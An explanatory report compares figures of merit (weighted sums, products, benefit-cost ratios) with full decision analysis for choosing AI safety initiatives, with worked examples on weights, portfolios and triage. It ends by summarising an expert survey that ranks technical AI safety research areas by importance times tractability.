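# Scoring and ranking AI safety initiatives: figures of merit compared with full decision analysis

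## What a figure of merit and a decision analysis each do

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or the loss of human control over them. A foundation may have to compare a laboratory study of how models behave when they are not being observed, a fellowship for new researchers and a campaign for a licensing law. None of these has a market price. Any results arrive years after the money is spent, and people who know the field well disagree about which of them would do any good.

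An initiative is any research project, organisation, programme or policy that competes for money or attention. One way to choose among initiatives is to compute a figure of merit, a single number for each option, and rank the options by that number. Another is to carry out a decision analysis, which means stating the options, the possible outcomes, and their probabilities and values, then comparing the options by expected value or utility. A figure of merit is in effect a shortcut to the answer a decision analysis would give, and it reaches the same answer only when certain assumptions hold. Both methods also rest on value judgements about what matters and how much, which evidence alone cannot settle.

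### Three forms of a figure of merit

The weighted sum is the standard form in multi-criteria decision analysis, the branch of the subject that deals with several objectives at once. Raters score each option on a handful of criteria, multiply each score by a criterion weight (the number that says how much one criterion counts against another) and add up the results:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

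Here V is an additive value function, vⱼ(a) is the value of option a on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), a manual for British public servants, the values usually run from 0 to 100 and the weights sum to 1.

Adding scores across criteria is valid only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the rate at which someone would trade one criterion for another doesn't depend on how the option does on a third. According to the Government Analysis Function, the practical sign that this condition fails is a rater who answers "it depends". For example, a grant maker asked how much a better research plan is worth against a more experienced team might reply that it depends on whether the team can get access to the models it wants to study. A plain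 weighted sum cannot represent that dependence.

Adding also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, which is sometimes wrong. Mitchell, Phaal and Athanassopoulou (2018) point out in *Scoring methods for evaluating and selecting early stage technology and innovation projects* that being easy does not make an uninteresting opportunity any better. They score the size of the opportunity and its feasibility separately, adding within each, and then multiply the two totals to get a figure of merit. They argue that this product approximates value divided by investment, which is a return on investment, because a less feasible project is more difficult and so needs a larger investment. Roughly 60% of some 40 project-selection charts they examined had this general form.

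People who compare whole problems, where Mitchell and his co-authors compare projects, often multiply three factors. Importance is how much solving the problem would help, tractability is how far extra resources would advance it, and neglectedness is how few resources it already gets. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by a careers-advice charity, uses slightly different names but defines the factors so that the units cancel:

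(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The product of the three factors is marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, which usually falls as funding grows. If solving the whole problem is worth I and r dollars solve a share p(r) of it, then marginal value at the current funding level R is I × p′(R). Tractability is R × p′(R) and neglectedness is 1/R, so the two Rs cancel. The identity is exact, but it holds only if the user scores the factors by these definitions. A rater who gives a problem 7 out of 10 for tractability on a general impression, or who drops one of the three factors, has not computed marginal value.

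An additive score can be a multiplicative score on a logarithmic scale. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* describes guidelines for scoring the three factors on a logarithmic scale and summing them. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, that sum ranks problems exactly as the product would. Each extra point then represents a fixed multiple, such as ten times as much, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum it represents a fixed amount.

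Multiplying scores requires a scale on which zero means none of the quantity being scored. If raters score two projects on two criteria from 1 to 5, and give the first project 5 and 1 and the second 2 and 2, the products are 5 and 4, so the first project wins. Relabelling the same scale from 0 to 4 changes the scores to 4 and 0 for the first project and 1 and 1 for the second. The products are then 0 and 1, so the second project wins, even though the raters' judgments haven't changed. A weighted sum would rank the projects the same way on both scales, because relabelling lowers every total by the same amount.

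The third form is the cost-effectiveness ratio, which divides benefit by cost or cost by benefit. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for appraising public spending in Britain, defines the benefit-cost ratio as the present value of the benefits that analysts can express in money, divided by the present value of the costs. Present values are adjusted for inflation and discounted for delay. Where money is a poor measure of benefit, the analyst can use a natural unit instead. For the gravest risks, that unit is often the basis point of existential risk, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A $20M programme that lowered the probability from 10% to 9.98% would buy two basis points at $10M each.

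A benefit-cost ratio can depend on whether the analyst counts a harm as a cost or subtracts it from the benefits. Suppose an initiative produces benefits worth 10, costs 4, and does incidental harm worth 2. Its ratio is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, if the harm counts as a cost, and 8 ÷ 4, or 2, if the harm is subtracted from the benefits. A rival with a ratio of 1.8 would rank above the initiative under the first convention and below it under the second. The net benefit is 4 in either case. HM Treasury notes the same ambiguity for carbon emissions and asks analysts to explain which convention they used.

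### What a weight means

A criterion weight is an exchange rate between two scales, so interpreting it requires knowing the range of each scale. For example, a funder might rate applicants on risk removed, which runs from 1 to 5 units among the applicants, and on researchers trained, which runs from 0 to 20. On each criterion the worst applicant gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the funder sets the weights at 0.6 for risk and 0.4 for researchers. Four units of risk removed are then worth 0.6 points, or 0.15 each, and 20 researchers trained are worth 0.4 points, or 0.02 each. The funder is therefore valuing one unit of risk removed as much as 7.5 researchers trained, whether or not that was the intention.

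Now the weakest applicants withdraw, and risk removed ranges only from 3 to 5. Under the same weights, a unit of risk removed is worth 0.30 points, or fifteen researchers. The exchange rate has doubled although the funder's views have not changed. To keep the original rate, the funder would have to change the weights to about 0.43 for risk and 0.57 for researchers.

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyers, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should carry little weight because it does little to distinguish them. Swing weighting accounts for this. The facilitator asks people to imagine each criterion moving from its worst level to its best, and to say which of these swings matters most. That swing gets 100, a swing that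 matters half as much gets 50, and so on. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that sum to 1.

People tend not to do this on their own. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared ways of eliciting weights and found that weights people stated directly, as judgements of importance, did not change with the range. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, likewise observe that many analysts assess weights from importance alone. Such weights still produce a ranking, but it is hard to say what preference the ranking expresses. Morton, Keisler and Salo (2016), in *Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis for Project Selection*, make this criticism of scoring models for research projects in general, but allow that the models probably help people organise their thoughts. HM Treasury recommends against using simple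 weighting and scoring at all.

Mitchell and colleagues would mostly do without weights. They ask the designers of a scoring tool to describe each level so that a 5 on one factor is as good a sign of success as a 5 on any other. This is sensible, and raters may find a concrete description easier to argue about than a percentage. But the trade-off between factors is now set by the wording of the scale, where a later reader may not think to look for it.

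A modest change of weights, of a size that a committee could easily disagree over, can change which option wins. In the UK government's worked example, option A scores 100, 75, 75 and 100 on four criteria and option C scores 80, 100, 40 and 30. With weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, A wins by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, C wins by 83 to 82.5.

### The steps of a decision analysis

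A decision analysis starts from the options, which should include carrying on as before. HM Treasury has its analysts draw up a long list, cut it to about five, and always keep "business as usual" on the shortlist as a benchmark. Analysts may use multi-criteria scoring to help cut the list, but not to choose from the shortlist, for which the Treasury requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

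For each option, the analyst then lists the possible outcomes and estimates the probability of each. A research grant might fail, produce a method that nobody adopts, or produce one that every major developer uses. The probabilities can come from records of similar projects where these exist, but for most AI safety work someone has to estimate them by judgement. The analyst also assigns a value to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results to get the option's expected value. A grant with a 20% chance of removing 30 units of risk and an 80% chance of removing none has an expected value of 6 units.

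A certain 5 units is worth less than that on average, yet some funders would prefer it. Risk attitude is how far a decision maker will give up expected value to avoid bad outcomes or the chance of achieving nothing. To represent it, the analyst replaces values with utilities and computes expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × u(x(a, s))

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s; p(s | a) is the probability of s if the funder chooses a, x(a, s) is the outcome of a in that state, and u is the utility of the outcome. If utility increases linearly with benefit, ranking by expected utility is the same as ranking by expected value. A utility curve that flattens as benefits grow represents aversion to risk. The additive value function given earlier contains no information about attitudes to risk, because it records only preferences among guaranteed outcomes. The Government Analysis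 Function warns that a standard multi-criteria exercise will not reveal these attitudes. Analysts learn them by asking people to choose between gambles and guaranteed outcomes.

The analysis includes constraints as well as values, such as the budget, scarce staff, legal limits, and projects that cannot start until others have finished. The analyst then tests how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, often by calculating a switching value, which is the figure an assumption would have to reach before the preferred option stopped being the best. If a grant is the best option at a 20% chance of success and would still be the best at 5%, the funder does not need to settle whether 20% is right.

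The last element is the option to learn before committing, which a ranking by score usually leaves out. A funder can pay for a pilot, wait for a result, or split a grant into stages. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. When that value exceeds the resources spent on learning and the losses from delay, the best choice is to learn first.

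All of this takes considerable effort. Mitchell and colleagues say that a full business plan for every project would always be preferable, but they recommend scoring in the early stages, when the information for such a plan does not exist. HM Treasury asks that effort be proportionate to the size and risk of a proposal, and cautions that assigning probabilities to scenarios can give an analysis spurious accuracy. On this view, a score is appropriate when using it instead of a full analysis is unlikely to change the choice. For rankings by benefit per dollar, there is fairly precise theory about when that condition holds.

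### When benefit per dollar picks the best portfolio

Most funders support several initiatives at once, so they are choosing a portfolio. With 20 candidates there are over a million possible portfolios, which makes it attractive to calculate one ratio for each project, rank the projects, and fund down the list until the money runs out. The argument is that moving a dollar from a project with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio that can still use it raises the total benefit. A portfolio is the best one only when no such move remains, and funding down the list produces that portfolio.

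Each step in that argument needs something to be true.

- There is one budget. If experienced supervisors are scarce as well as money, a project that is cheap in dollars may be expensive in supervisors, and a single ratio cannot reflect both.
- Projects are divisible, so that a dollar can actually move, and part of the money buys a proportionate part of the benefit. Where returns diminish within a project, the relevant ratio is that of the next dollar, and the project belongs on the list in slices.
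- Benefits are independent: what one project achieves does not depend on which others the funder supports.
- Everyone accepts one measure of benefit, with a true zero. The Government Analysis Function insists on the zero, which has to mean "worth no investment". If it only means "worst of the applicants", as it does in many scoring exercises, dividing by cost gives a meaningless number.

Because of the last condition, HM Treasury restricts its summary metrics to comparing different ways of meeting the same objectives. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found a continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios, and the department then stated that it does not allocate funds simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios.

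Morton and colleagues examine the independence condition most closely. Projects can share costs, as when two teams use one office, and one project can require another or rule it out. Benefits can also interact, so that two projects together are worth more or less than the sum of each alone. Checking for these interactions is laborious, since 100 projects form 4,950 pairs, and some practitioners deliberately leave them out of the model and deal with the few important ones in discussion. If preferences between projects are independent, a portfolio's value is the sum of its projects' scores. Each score can be the product of two positive ratings, because adding up such products also passes the formal tests.

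A small example shows what happens when conditions fail. A funder has $10M and three candidate initiatives. A costs $4M and removes 4 units of risk, B costs $6M and removes 5.4, and C costs $7M and removes 7.7. A removes 1.0 units per million dollars, B removes 0.9 and C removes 1.1, so ranking by this ratio puts C first, then A, then B.

If the projects are divisible, the funder can follow the list and pay for all of C and three quarters of A. This removes 10.7 units, more than any other use of the $10M could.

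If each project is all or nothing, the funder buys C, has $3M left, and can afford neither of the others. The total is 7.7 units. A decision analysis would treat the portfolios as the options. Apart from funding nothing, four of them fit the budget:

| Portfolio | Cost | Units removed if benefits are independent | Units removed if A and B overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $4M | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B alone | $6M | 5.4 | 5.4 |
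| C alone | $7M | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| A and B | $10M | 9.4 | 6.7 |

If the benefits are independent, the best portfolio is the two projects that the ratio ranked lowest. Mathematicians call choosing the best portfolio within a budget the knapsack problem, and they call funding down a ranked list the greedy method. The Government Analysis Function notes that this method is guaranteed to find the best portfolio only if the budget runs out exactly at the end of a project. An $11M budget would have met that condition here, since C and A together cost $11M and remove 11.7 units. The shortfall from funding down the list is at most what the unspent money would have bought at the next project's ratio, which is 3 units in this case. Such a shortfall is negligible for a funder with hundreds of small grants, but it can be a third of the achievable total for one with $10M and three large proposals.

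The final column supposes that A and B overlap, perhaps because both would train the same people, and that B loses half its benefit when A is also in the portfolio. The pair now removes 4 + 2.7 = 6.7 units, and C is the best choice again. Choosing by the ratio gave C all along, but it is right here only by luck, because the ratio does not account for overlap.

The useful figure here is the switching value, the loss from overlap at which the better choice changes. A and B together beat C as long as the overlap destroys less than 1.7 of B's 5.4 units, or about 31%. A funder who is sure which side of that threshold the loss falls on needs no further study. If no overlap and the loss of half of B's units are equally likely, the pair has an expected value of 8.05 units and narrowly beats C. A funder who could learn which is true before deciding would choose the pair if there were no overlap and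 C if half were lost. This would raise the expected value to 8.55 units, so the information is worth half a unit of risk.

### Where value judgements enter

The example assumed that everyone agrees on what a "unit of risk" is. In practice somebody has to decide. A full decision analysis needs such decisions as much as a crude score does, and they enter any scheme in the same places.

- What counts as benefit. A score in basis points of existential risk gives no credit for preventing fraud or discrimination. A monetary ratio leaves out whatever analysts cannot price, and HM Treasury names national security as something they generally cannot.
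- Whose benefit. The Green Book counts residents of the United Kingdom, with exceptions such as foreign aid. It also allows analysts to give more weight to gains for poorer households: a pound to a group on half the median income can count as about £2.46.
- Over what period. The standard Green Book discount rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, and the Treasury has said that it will cut this to 3%, as WDEZ reported. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, had recommended 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for those that insure society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness, with lower rates after year 30. On their schedules £1M of benefit 50 years away is worth about £250,000 today in the first class and £520,000 in the second. Part of any such rate reflects a preference for sooner over later as such, and they report that some views of welfare put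 that part at zero.
- How criteria trade off. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another, and lists 12 mistakes that people make in setting them. Weights, aligned scales and prices are all ways of writing such trade-offs down.
- How raters are combined. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 have the same average as three scores of 6. The median favours the first project, and a rule that any rater may veto favours the second.
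- What attitude to risk is taken. Ranking by expected value is itself an attitude, one of indifference to risk. Mitchell and colleagues let a selection committee lean towards the top or the bottom of each project's range of scores, according to its tolerance for risk.

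## Research managers' scoring models and how they performed

Companies with research laboratories were choosing among uncertain projects long before anyone funded AI safety. Morton and colleagues trace published criteria for such choices back to 1957, and managers still use scoring models today. Mitchell and colleagues reproduce a typical one, based on a tool that the chemicals company DuPont used for new products. Managers score each project 10, 3 or 1 on each of seven factors, including fit with strategy, competitive advantage and net present value (discounted returns minus costs). The project's figure of merit is the average of the seven scores.

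The boundaries between ratings matter a good deal. The DuPont tool rates a net present value of $10M to $50M as a 3 and anything higher as a 10, so projects worth $11M and $49M get the same rating. A project worth $51M scores seven points more than either, enough to outweigh a drop from 3 to 1 on three other factors. Mitchell and colleagues saw no clear reason to use the same uneven steps for all seven factors.

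### Moore and Baker's comparison

Moore and Baker (1969) investigated how much such details matter in *Computational Analysis of Scoring Models for R and D Project Selection*. They compared the rankings from scoring models with the results of two economic methods, a profitability index and a linear programming model. The profitability index ranks projects by the present value of their returns per dollar invested. The linear programming model searches for the most valuable set of projects that fits within the limits on money and other resources.

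In this comparison, a scoring model's performance depended heavily on decisions made while building it. Moore and Baker name four: how the project data are distributed, how the model treats time, how many rating intervals it has, and how wide they are. They thought the most serious shortcoming of the published models was that their builders had made these decisions rather arbitrarily, without recognising the effect on the scores.

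Each decision could change a ranking. Suppose 18 of 20 projects are worth less than $10M and the other two are worth $45M and $50M. Five intervals of $10M each put all 18 smaller projects in the bottom category, so the criterion doesn't separate them. Intervals that hold four projects each spread the smaller projects across all five categories, but put two of them in the top category with the two large ones. Adding intervals reduces the rounding, although Mitchell and colleagues think that more than five levels probably implies more precision than a scoring tool can provide. A rating for total returns treats $1M next year and $1M in ten years as equal, but at a 10% discount rate the later sum is worth less than half as much.

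Many writers of the period recommended multiplying the ratings because this spreads out the scores. With six criteria rated from 1 to 5, sums run from 6 to 30 and products from 1 to 15,625. But Moore and Baker found that the additive index had important advantages. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a wider spread does not in itself improve it, and products are very sensitive to small disagreements at the bottom of a scale. If one project has ratings of 5, 5 and 1 and another has 4, 3 and 3, the products are 25 and 36, and the second project ranks higher. If a rater gives the first project a 2 instead of the 1, its product doubles to 50 and the order reverses. The first project has the higher sum either way, by 11 to 10 or 12 to 10. Multiplying is still right when the quantities combine that way, as a payoff and its probability do.

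Comparing scores with the results of economic methods made sense for companies that wanted profit, but it did not show which projects later succeeded. A score could also disagree with a profitability index because it included something the index left out. Rubenstein, Baker and colleagues (1970), in *Final Report on a Series of Studies on the Design Requirements*, instead compared scores with the final choices made at the corporate headquarters of a large manufacturing firm. Evaluators rated projects on six attributes, and the researchers multiplied the six average ratings together, but the product did not predict the choices satisfactorily. Two other scoring systems, fitted statistically to the firm's decisions, predicted them significantly better and needed fewer ratings. However, headquarters may have chosen badly, in which case a system that predicted its choices would be of little use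 for picking good projects.

### How a change of scale reverses two projects

The width of the intervals on a rating scale can change a ranking even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a company rates projects from 1 to 5 on expected annual profit and on feasibility, and weights the two equally. Project X would earn $9M and rates 2 for feasibility. Project Y would earn $3M and rates 4. At first the profit scale runs from zero to $10M in five steps of $2M. Then someone proposes a project that could earn $24M, and the company extends the scale to $25M, in five steps of $5M.

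| Project | Score with profit scale of $0–10M | Score with profit scale of $0–25M |
|---|---|---|
| X ($9M, feasibility 2) | (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.5 | (2 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.0 |
| Y ($3M, feasibility 4) | (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.0 | (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |

X wins on the first scale and Y on the second, although neither project has changed. A point of feasibility counts for as much as $2M of profit on the first scale and $5M on the second. Since X earns $6M more and Y is two points more feasible, X is the better choice only if a point of feasibility is worth less than $3M. The company has never discussed what a point is worth, and weighting profit and feasibility "50% each" does not settle it.

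The order still reverses if the profit rating rises smoothly from 1 at the bottom of the scale to 5 at the top, instead of in coarse steps. X then leads 3.3 to 3.1 on the first scale and trails 2.22 to 2.74 on the second. The reversal happens once the top of the scale passes $12M.

### When equal weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for crude scores in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of several variables. Dawes calls it proper if its weights are set statistically to fit the outcome as well as possible, and improper if they are set any other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had compared both kinds with human judges on several existing datasets. The table gives the correlation between prediction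 and outcome in four comparisons, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
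| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the judges, provided that each had the right sign. The judges in the last row were an admissions committee, and their figure is based on only 23 students, but the pattern is the same in every row. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking out the relevant variables but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the individual features they had recorded did.

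Equal weights compare best with fitted weights when data are scarce. Dawes puts the threshold at about 15 or 20 observations per variable, below which fitted weights pick up too much noise. In his table, the study of psychiatric patients had 861 cases and 11 variables, or about 78 cases per variable, and fitted weights predicted clearly better. The studies of grades had 90 students and 10 variables, or 9 per variable, and equal weights predicted slightly better. A funder of AI safety research usually has no measured outcomes to fit weights to, and Dawes also recommends an improper model, such as equal weights, in that situation.

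Equal weighting requires relevant variables, and it must be known whether a higher value on each is better or worse. The variables must also be standardised, meaning put on scales with the same spread. Dawes calls equal weighting without this step "nonsensical", and the example of projects X and Y shows why. If these conditions hold, equal weighting may still work well when the true relationship isn't additive. In one experiment, the true value of each item was a sum of products of three dimensions, and an equally weighted sum of those dimensions still correlated 0.97 with it.

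The variables should not be negatively correlated with one another either. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated variables, X and Y, for which the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 despite their very different weights. More generally, if the variables are standardised and have a correlation of ρ, the two scores have a correlation of (4 + 5ρ) ÷ (5 + 4ρ). This falls to 0.50 when ρ is −0.5 and to zero when ρ is −0.8. Screening tends to create negative correlations, so a funder's choice of weights matters most on a shortlist. Once the funder has rejected the proposals that are both unimportant and infeasible, a remaining proposal with a low rating on one criterion is likely to have a high rating on the other.

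Dawes's variables are clues to a single outcome, such as a student's grades, so researchers can check whether the weights were good. A criterion weight in a funding decision may instead be a value judgement, and no data on outcomes could show that a funder was wrong to care more about preventing extinction than about preventing discrimination. For such weights, the relevant test of a simplified method is how closely it reproduces the choices that the decision maker's own weights would lead to. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) reported such a test on simulated decisions. Weights from judgements that contained random error did substantially better than equal weights in every case, whether the judgements were stated ratios or only rankings of the criteria.

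Ranking the criteria is a compromise that takes little effort. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight rules for turning a ranking into weights with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in real decisions. One of the best rules makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it, so four criteria would get weights of about 39%, 28%, 20% and 14%.

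Dawes describes one dispute over values that equal weights helped to settle. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse injuries. Each side brought in its own ballistics experts. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the experts only to rate bullets on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. Because it beat the old bullet on every criterion, it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Weights were needed only to choose among eight bullets that no other bullet beat outright. Most of the benefit came from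 having policymakers set the aims and experts rate the bullets against them.

### What better estimates and weights add

Dawes measured success by correlation, but a funder wants to know how much more good a better score would do. Keisler's *Value of information in portfolio decision analysis* (2004) addressed this by simulating portfolios of projects of uncertain value. It compared funding projects at random with funding them in order of expected net present value per dollar of cost, using either rough estimates or the better ones a decision analysis would supply. Ranking projects this way often added more value than refining the estimates, even though refining them was more expensive.

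A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose all projects cost the same, their true values and scores follow a joint normal distribution, and the funder funds the fifth with the highest scores. The average funded project then exceeds the average applicant by about 1.4 × r × σ, where r is the correlation between score and true value and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. A crude score with an r of 0.5 gains 0.70σ over choosing at random, where r is 0. Improving the score until r is 0.8, which might take months of work, gains another 0.42σ. The formula does not apply if a handful of projects are worth hundreds of times as much as the rest. In that case, missing one of them could lose more value than carefully ranking all the others could gain.

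Keisler (2008), in *The value of assessing weights in multi-criteria portfolio decision analysis*, did the same for criterion weights. Each simulated project had scores on several attributes, and the best possible portfolio came from applying the correct weights and funding projects by value per dollar. Keisler counted that portfolio as 100% of the achievable gain and random funding as zero, then used this scale to rate rules that took less work. These rules used equal weights, a single attribute picked at random, or the weights of one randomly chosen stakeholder. Which kind of effort was worthwhile depended on the conditions in the simulation.

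The normal model gives an idea of what those conditions might be. If n attributes are independent and have the same spread, and the correct weights wᵢ sum to 1, equal weights capture this share of the gain:

1 ÷ √(n × Σ wᵢ²)

If the correct weights are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the share captured by equal weights is 91%, compared with an average of 46% for one attribute chosen at random. But if one attribute deserves 85% and the other three deserve 5% each, equal weights capture only 59%. A committee that mostly agrees that several things matter therefore loses little by using equal weights instead of arguing at length over the weights, but a funder who cares almost entirely about one outcome should not use equal weights.

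How good a shortcut looks depends heavily on the baseline. Kantu and Durbach (2024), in *An application of portfolio decision heuristics*, tested simple selection rules with a South African research institute, using 24 artificial proposals modelled on real ones, 11 criteria and three referees. The rules produced portfolios worth more than 90% of the best possible. That percentage is a share of total value, with nothing subtracted for what random choice would have achieved. In one illustrative portfolio of four proposals, the scores run from 63.6 to 76.8 out of 100. Four proposals that each scored 63.6 would already reach 90% of that portfolio's value, leaving aside any bonus for proposals that complement each other. Keisler's scale is a harder test because it counts random funding as zero.

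Fuller analysis sometimes changes decisions. At a maker of capital goods, Rubenstein and colleagues introduced a procedure in which staff gave probabilities for a range of outcomes and a computer simulated the payoffs. In a pilot on 31 projects that the company had already accepted, the proposers of two recommended dropping them after seeing the analysis, and a third had its research strategy seriously revised. Nearly all the staff welcomed the chance to state how uncertain they were, but a significant share found it extremely difficult to turn their intuitions into numbers. Later evaluations took each participant one and a half to two hours. However, *Utility and Perceived Acceptability of R&D Project Selection Models*, a 1973 study of three expected-value models in five other organisations, found the models largely unacceptable to the managers who would have used them.

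### Triage

If a full analysis would change the decision on only a few projects, it makes sense to look for those projects first. Triage uses a rough score to accept the clearly good projects and reject the clearly bad ones, leaving only those near the funding line for detailed assessment. Mitchell and colleagues have raters give each project a plausible best and worst score. On their scales, the line between acceptable and unacceptable projects is 16 out of a possible 64. A project with a range of 20 to 35 is probably safe to fund, one with a range of 4 to 12 can be rejected, and one with a range of 10 to 24 needs more study.

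Concentrating on the middle makes sense because information has no value to a decision it cannot change. Suppose a project is worth either 10 units more or 10 units less than its rough estimate, with equal probability, and a study would reveal which. If the estimate is 15 units above the next-best use of the money, the true value is 5 or 25 above, so the funder should pay for the project either way and the study is worth nothing. If the estimate is only 2 units above, the true value is 12 above or 8 below. Funding the project without a study gains 2 units on average. Funding it only if the study shows the higher value gains 6 on average, so the study is worth up to 4 units.

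Triage can also deal with disagreement about weights. Morton and colleagues describe a version that finds the best portfolio under every set of weights the decision maker might accept. Projects that appear in all of these portfolios are accepted, and those that appear in none are rejected. Their example is furnishing a flat on a limited budget, with comfort and appearance as the criteria. Whatever the weights, the best portfolio includes the bookshelves, radio, pot plant and coffee table and leaves out the television. Only the sofa, dining table and DVD player depend on the relative weights of comfort and appearance, so the occupants need only discuss those three.

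In Keisler's 2004 simulations, triage rules were useful but not robust. The obvious danger is that the rough score is consistently wrong in one direction. If a committee's criteria undervalue unfamiliar kinds of research, the best unfamiliar proposals will score well below the cutoff and nobody will look at them again. Overconfident raters give ranges that are too narrow, which has the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping some of the least bad rejects for reconsideration. A funder could also fully assess a few randomly chosen rejects to see how often the rough score excludes good proposals.

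## A survey that ranked 105 research areas by importance times tractability

Funders of AI safety research have few measured outcomes to check a scoring model against, so most scoring in the field starts from expert opinion. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe *Expert Survey* as the first ranking of a comprehensive set of technical research areas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it. The survey ranks research that might reduce risks, whereas some expert panels rank the risks themselves. Its figure of merit is importance multiplied by tractability, each rated on a five-point scale.

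### What the experts rated

The list had 105 areas in 20 categories, ranging from interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to data centre security. O'Brien and colleagues drew it up from recent reviews and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They left out policy and governance, so the ranking could not include, for example, a campaign for a licensing law.

Invitations went to 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of papers chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about one in ten. Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated areas within them. Together they made 546 assessments, about ten per respondent but only about five per area.

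For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements:

- Importance: "Resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions", followed by "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. A bracket defines severe harm as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact".
- Tractability: "An additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years", followed by "would lead to significant, measurable advancements in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges".

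Answers ran from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Respondents could also answer "I don't know" or skip an area. For each area, O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings on each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They multiplied the averages because they thought an area had to score well on both statements to deserve priority.

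They then excluded 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, which left 76. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models, such as robots. Few respondents rated these areas, probably because few worked on them. An appendix lists them all, but a funder who looks only at the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low score.

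### The top of the ranking and the important but hard areas

O'Brien and colleagues list these 15 areas as most promising, with the number of raters in brackets. An LLM is a large language model, and LLM agents are systems that use one to carry out multi-step tasks.

| Rank | Research area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
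| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting latent or previously unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
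| 7 | Metrics and evaluations for multi-agent systems | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |
| 11 | Safety and emergent behaviour when agents interact | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
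| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 17.50 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The top area was forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Six of the top ten were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test whether a model could, for example, help build a weapon or deceive its overseers. The mathematical theory of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom, and the last area scored 4.67.

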